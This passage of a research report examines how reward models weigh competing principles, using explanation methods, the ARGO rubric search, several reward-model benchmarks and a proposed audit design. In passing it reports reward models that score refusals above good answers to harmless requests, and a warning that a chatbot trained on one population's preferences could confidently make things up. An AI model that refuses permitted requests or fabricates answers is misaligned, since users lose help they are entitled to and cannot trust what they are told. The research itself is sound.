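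Another problem is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. *RewardExplainer* addresses this by testing each explanation in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. Explanations from a model trained on the test results passed both tests 48% of the time for one reward model, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's explanations and 21% for attributes chosen from Jiang and colleagues' list. The last figure is a little unfair to the older method, which tests every attribute instead of having GPT-4o pick three. Even with the trained explainer, more than half of the explanations failed at least one test, although they seemed plausible.

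Even passing both tests doesn't prove an explanation correct. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favours a direct answer at the start. A reply that wrongly suggested cattle have wings scored 0.30. After an edit added an opening statement that cattle cannot fly, it scored 3.03, but the edit had made the reply more correct as well as more direct. The edit to the better reply is more informative because it moved the denial from the beginning to the end without deleting it. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75, so directness seems to matter, but less than the first edit suggests.

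Neither study asked annotators to judge the altered responses, so the results describe only the reward model. They also rank principles by how sensitive the model's scores are to each one, which can differ from which principle prevails in a conflict. A model may react strongly to small changes in clarity and still put privacy first whenever the two conflict. Testing for this would require edits that improve a response on one principle and worsen it on the other.

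### ARGO: a rubric that reproduces the choices

OpenAI researchers describe a method that comes closer to a stated order. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, use a method called ARGO to search for a written rubric with which a language model makes the same choices as a reward model. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(A \succ B \mid x),\; P_{\text{judge}}(A \succ B \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

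The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance, the divergence is 0.09 when the judge gives it 60% and 0.33 when the judge gives it 40%. Matching probabilities makes the rubric account for the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second, the judge, applies them to pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the writer to produce rubrics that agree better with the reward model. The researchers also revise the writer's instructions based on earlier attempts.

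ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the choices of population A and the other on those of population B. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A's model put relevance first and concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and steps, second. Accuracy came fourth, and the rubric described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for B's model put accuracy second, after delivering exactly what the user requested. It also had a safety category, which included protecting personal information.

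This is more useful for studying priorities than a list of features, because it shows which qualities one reward model favours at the expense of others. Sodhi and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on population A's preferences could confidently produce what people ask for while making more things up. However, the two groups differed in the prompts and responses they saw as well as in their preferences, so the rubrics don't isolate a difference in values.

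It's also uncertain how much of the order comes from the reward model. Halfway through training, some of the rubrics for population B included explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. Later rubrics dropped most of the weights, left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreed better with the reward model. But when the judge combines the criteria, part of the order comes from the judge. The researchers give no figure for how well the judge would have done without a rubric, so it's hard to say how much the rubric contributed.

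A rubric can agree with a reward model's choices even if the model doesn't use the rubric's criteria, because many rubrics could lead to similar choices. A direct test would give the reward model an accurate answer without deliverables and a concrete answer with a small error, then vary the size of the error.

For population A, the researchers also ran ARGO on users' raw labels instead of the reward model's. Rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on raw labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which is plausible, but the comparison is ambiguous. If they tested both sets of rubrics against the reward model's choices, the rubrics trained on those choices had an advantage. If they tested each set against its own kind of label, noise in the raw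 labels would lower the accuracy of the raw-label rubrics even if they described people's priorities perfectly.

For this report's question, what those two sets of rubrics contain matters more than how accurate they are. If the rubrics from the raw labels ranked accuracy above deliverables and those from the reward model ranked deliverables first, the order would have changed in training. If both ranked deliverables first, the reward model would have learned what the users preferred. OpenAI's article compares only how accurate the two sets are, so it doesn't show whether the order changed.

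### Applying one method to labels and model

Researchers need to describe the labels and the reward model with the same features, on the same pairs of responses, to find where their priorities differ. Training a separate autoencoder for each won't work, because the two may split the same differences between responses into different features. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model check every dataset for the same fixed list of features when they compared preferences across datasets.

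Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide another possible vocabulary in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its chatbot Claude into 329 descriptions of behaviour, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harm. A language model scored responses on 89 of these, and the researchers estimated the weight each would need to reproduce a set of rankings made by language models. The same calculation would work with human labels or a reward model's scores.

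Suppose researchers select pairs of replies in which privacy and helpfulness conflict, and estimate the weight of privacy minus the weight of helpfulness at several stages. A difference of +0.8 means the reply protecting privacy wins 69% of the time. The table gives three invented results.

| What the researchers fit | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
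| First saved copy of the reward model | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Finished model, on training pairs | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Finished model, on new pairs | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

All three models rank helpfulness first on new pairs, so a test on those pairs alone could hardly distinguish them. Model 1 probably inherited its order from the base model, and the labels didn't change it enough. Model 2's order started close to its annotators' and moved away during training, which suggests a spurious feature or interference from other labels. Model 3 learned the annotators' order on the training pairs but didn't apply it to new ones, so it may have memorised the training pairs.

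Researchers could already try this, because Christian and colleagues have published the copies of their reward models that they saved during training. These copies can score whole responses as well as single words.

The comparison has to allow for noise. Random labelling errors shrink the weights fitted to annotators' choices, while a reward model's consistency enlarges the weights fitted to its choices. Fitting the probabilities implied by the model's margins, rather than its choices, reduces this problem if the model is reasonably well calibrated. The order of the weights and the ratios between them are safer to compare than their absolute size.

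Researchers should also check how well the features predict the reward model's margins. If the features miss a third of the signal, as in Movva and colleagues' study, the model's ranking may depend on something they don't capture. A difference in weights is also only a correlation. To confirm it, researchers could edit responses so that one protects privacy a little better but is less helpful, then show both versions to annotators and to the reward model. If annotators prefer the edited version but the model scores it lower, the two do weigh those principles differently.

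## What reward model benchmarks show about priorities

A developer choosing a reward model usually starts with its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses that the benchmark's makers have marked as right or wrong. The score measures how often the model agrees with the makers. Whether high or low, it doesn't show how closely the model's ranking of principles matches that of its own annotators.

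### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, gathered 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, and measured reward models' pairwise accuracy on them. The prompts fall into four sections:

- **Chat** (358 prompts) has ordinary requests.
- **Chat Hard** (456) includes trick items in which the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different question.
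- **Safety** (740) has requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming.
- **Reasoning** (1,431) sets correct mathematics and code against faulty versions.

A fifth section, made up of older test sets such as Anthropic's helpfulness data, counts half as much as the others. Lambert and colleagues gave it less weight partly because the labels are noisy. Disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on such sets to 60–70%.

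The Safety section comes closest to testing priorities, but only when its subsets are read separately. The table shows four of the models tested. The first three are chatbots trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities imply a score for each response.

| Model | Safety score | Prefers to refuse dangerous requests | Prefers to answer safe requests with alarming words |
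|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 83.9% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 82.6% | 93.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 76.3% | 93.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 54.3% | 18.0% | 94.8% |

StableLM and Tulu have almost the same safety score, but StableLM scores a refusal above a good answer in over 40% of the harmless cases, and Tulu does so in under 10%. A developer who saw only the total would not know which model favours refusals more.

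RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The benchmark covers safety and mathematics, and also tests whether a reward model can spot factual errors, tell whether a response follows precise instructions (such as ending every sentence with an emoji) and reject answers to the wrong question.

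The sixth subset, Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0 points, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 0.8. The order is correct, but the model fails the second test because the gap between red and green is 1.8 points and the gap between green and brown is only 0.4. Ties is the only subset in which the strength of a preference affects the benchmark score.

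### What a score predicts, and where the best models stand

Developers can use a reward model without further training by having a chatbot write several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward model score. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses selected using it.

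A reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it worked in RLHF. The researchers trained the same chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average result on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the average to 60.2, while one that scored 72.9 raised it only to 54.5. The researchers think this is because the lower-scoring reward model had the same base model as the chatbot and the other did not. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the top reward models, the original RewardBench score was negatively correlated with the results of RLHF.

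Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list, 84.1. It scores 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on precise instructions. *PoEM* (2026) reports the same overall score for this model, and scores between 61 and 76 for five smaller models from the same family trained on the same preference data.

General-purpose language models can now do slightly better than the Skywork model when they have written guidance. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write instructions for judging each subject, using 100 of the benchmark's own items and their right answers. With these instructions, the same model averaged 86.8% on the remaining items, up from 68.3%. The test covered five subjects and left out Ties. The Skywork model averages 84.7% on the same five subjects, though on the full set of items.

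The model's accuracy on safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4% when only its instructions changed, so it could evidently already tell a refusal from a harmful answer. It probably lacked information about which of the two the benchmark's makers wanted in each kind of case. A low safety score can therefore reflect a different standard rather than a failure to detect harm.

### Why benchmarks contain few conflicts

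Benchmark makers need an answer they can defend for each item, so they tend to remove cases where reasonable people would rank two principles differently. For the safety subset, Malik and colleagues excluded four categories of request, including subjective and underspecified questions, because developers still disagree about how a model should respond.

The researchers also avoided unclear comparisons when testing precise instructions. A response can follow an instruction but be poor in other ways, or be excellent but break the instruction, and they saw no obvious way to say which was better. They therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that quality would be about equal. They also dropped instructions that ruined the response, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These choices are sensible for a test with one right answer,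 but they mean that, by design, the benchmark doesn't test whether reward models put obedience before quality.

Some contested cases remain. In one safety item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The answer marked correct is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring, and the three marked wrong give instructions. An annotator who thinks adults may take that risk would choose one of the three, and a reward model that learned this annotator's priorities would lose the point. This happened on a larger scale to the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes. It scored low on safety largely because the voters disliked refusals.

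Frick and colleagues replaced the benchmark makers' answers with people's votes. Their benchmark includes 16,038 choices by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. However, they removed conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as potentially harmful, which probably removed many conflicts between helpfulness and avoiding harm. The voters also didn't label a given reward model's training data, unless that model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

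### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately tests the conflict between a response's style and its correctness. It contains a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each response has three versions: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with headings and lists. Comparing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the same style in three "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in three "hard" ones.

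In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

The model with the best average in 2024 was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Scores have since risen a great deal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a Skywork model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, that gets 93.5% on the hard comparisons and 96.0% overall. Reward models therefore no longer have to favour style over correctness, at least for the kinds of error the benchmark covers, though the smallest model in that family still gets only 54.8% on the hard comparisons.

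Averages can mislead here too. In the 2024 results, two chatbots used as reward models averaged 64.8% and 63.8%. The first got 69.4% of hard comparisons right and 57.5% of easy ones, so it leaned towards short, plain responses. The second got 37.7% of hard comparisons right and 86.9% of easy ones, so it leaned strongly the other way.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of chatbots trained with the reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Both correlations are based on only four reward models, and neither was statistically significant.

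### Preferences that change with the request

In most benchmarks, one response counts as better for every user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests whether reward models can change their choice when the user wants something different. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response, and the other three responses count as wrong for that prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

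Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including some general-purpose language models used as judges. The highest accuracy on pairwise comparisons was 70.0%. The highest accuracy at picking the right response out of four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many reward models seem to favour much the same kind of response to every request, even when the prompt asks for something different.

The benchmark also has two paraphrases of every prompt. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy put the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in only 58% of cases. A ranking of principles measured with a single wording may therefore also change when the prompt is reworded.

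RMGAP tests preferences about style, not conflicts between values. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the safety section contains only harmless requests, with refusals filtered out. It's closer to a test of following instructions than of inferring unstated preferences.

### An audit of social values

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models in four domains that standard benchmarks barely cover. They converted existing datasets into pairs of responses. Three domains have labelled right answers: safety (a safe response against an unsafe one), moral norms (an action that follows a social norm against one that breaks it) and ethical reasoning (questions about justice, duty, virtue, utility and common sense). The fourth domain, social bias, has two tests. One of them has no right answers, so there they measured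 which way each model leaned.

The five strong reward models studied closely were right on 84 to 92% of safety pairs, 88 to 95% of moral norm pairs and 70 to 75% of ethics pairs. A different model led in each domain, and the one with the highest RewardBench score led in none.

One test of social bias used StereoSet, a dataset in which a short context is followed by a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or an unrelated sentence. The researchers report each model's log-odds of preferring the anti-stereotypical sentence to the stereotypical one, so zero means no overall preference. The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with the log-odds converted to shares.

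| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model looks neutral overall only because it favours stereotypes about gender and jobs and disfavours those about race. The result for religion could be due to chance, since there are so few pairs. The same could happen with principles. A reward model might favour privacy too often over helpfulness and too rarely over free speech, and these errors would cancel out in an average over all of privacy's conflicts.

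Different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, a set of sentences that differ only in their pronouns, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

One comparison set avoiding stereotypes against relevance. Given a stereotypical sentence that fitted the context and an unrelated one, four of the five models scored the fitting sentence higher in 87 to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56%, so it appeared to put avoiding stereotypes above relevance. But when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it favoured the unrelated sentence in only about 13% of pairs, so the apparent priority depended on how they had posed the task.

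Wording mattered in the ethics tests as well. In the utilitarian subset, a model has to score the more pleasant of two situations higher. The researchers first used the same general question for every item, and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM model had an accuracy of 0.417, worse than guessing. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, its accuracy rose to 0.693, and all five models scored between 0.693 and 0.787. INF-ORM's low first score was mostly due to a prompt that didn't specify the task, rather than a rejection of utilitarian reasoning. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against reading such differences as differences in ethical judgment.

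They then asked whether RewardBench scores predict any of this. Scores were available for 24 of the models, 11 of them chatbots trained with DPO and 13 dedicated reward models. The table gives rank correlations with the RewardBench score.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
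| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Models with higher scores were better at recognising safe and moral responses and more likely to avoid racial stereotypes, but not gender ones. The negative correlation for gender isn't good evidence that better reward models are more sexist. It could be chance, and it came from the difference between the two kinds of model. The DPO chatbots were close to neutral, while most dedicated reward models preferred gender stereotypes whatever their score. Among dedicated reward models, the correlation between score and recognising safe and moral responses also shrinks to a level that chance could explain.

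The correlation for race disappears when the researchers compare models only with others from the same base model family. They conclude that a model's family is a better predictor of stereotype avoidance than its benchmark score. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, although developers who use the same base model often use similar preference data.

The audit measures reward models against the labels and categories of existing datasets. It doesn't include the annotators' own choices on these pairs, so it can't show whether a preference for gender stereotypes came from the annotators or arose in training.

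### Designing an audit of priorities

To test whether a reward model ranks principles differently from the people who labelled its training data, researchers would need the same people to label conflicts between principles that the model had not seen in training, using the same instructions as before. The workers behind an old dataset such as HH-RLHF may be impossible to find again, so it's best to plan the audit while collecting the data and to set some conflicts aside before training.

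The set should contain equal numbers of each conflict type, even types that are rare in ordinary use. Covering a few types that matter to the developer, such as helpfulness against privacy, is more useful than covering every combination thinly. People should check which principle each response favours, since a language model's error here would affect every later result.

Researchers need to control for style, as RM-Bench does. They could write a short and a long version of both the helpful reply and the private one, then pair them so that each reply is the longer one half the time. They could do the same with warm and neutral tones. Rewriting can change more than style, so annotators should judge the rewritten replies afresh. Each prompt should also come in several wordings. The reward model can score all of them with very little compute, and annotators need to judge enough of them to show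 whether people's choices also change with the wording.

The number of pairs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose annotators side with privacy in 70% of its conflicts with helpfulness and the reward model in 60%. Let *d* be this difference, 0.10, and *q* the share of pairs on which the model and a single annotator choose differently. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

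$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{q - d^2}{d^2}$$

Reward models disagree with about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, and conflicts are probably harder than most pairs, so 0.35 is a reasonable guess for *q*. The formula then gives about 270 pairs for one conflict type. A difference of 20 points would need about 60 pairs, and a difference of five points would need about 1,090. The HH-RLHF test set that Buyl and colleagues used has roughly 350 to 470 pairs with a conflict of any type.

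If people typically split 80 to 20 on a pair, collecting five labels per pair lowers the requirement from 270 pairs to about 170 but raises the number of labels from 270 to about 830. New pairs are therefore a better use of money for measuring the average rate. Some repeated labels are still necessary, because one label per pair can't show whether an annotator made a mistake or people really disagree. A reasonable compromise for each type would be 300 pairs, with five labels on 60 of them and one on the rest, for a total of 540 labels. The same annotators should also label some pairs again after a week or so.

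Testing ten conflict types would take 3,000 pairs on this plan. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and a strict correction for that raises the minimum from 270 pairs per type to about 450, or 4,500 in total. That is still small compared with the training sets of 100,000 pairs or more that developers already pay for.

A smaller set of control pairs, in which both replies are equally helpful but only one protects someone's privacy, would help to explain any difference. If the reward model doesn't reliably score the one that protects privacy higher, it probably fails to detect the privacy problem or gives it almost no weight. If it does, but favours helpfulness more often than people do when the two conflict, it detects the problem but gives privacy too little weight relative to helpfulness.

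For every conflict type, the results should give the annotators' rate, the reward model's rate, the difference between them and the probabilities implied by the model's margins. With 270 pairs, an annotator rate of 70% and a model rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 points. This would show that the model undervalues privacy compared with its annotators, but the size of the difference would remain uncertain.
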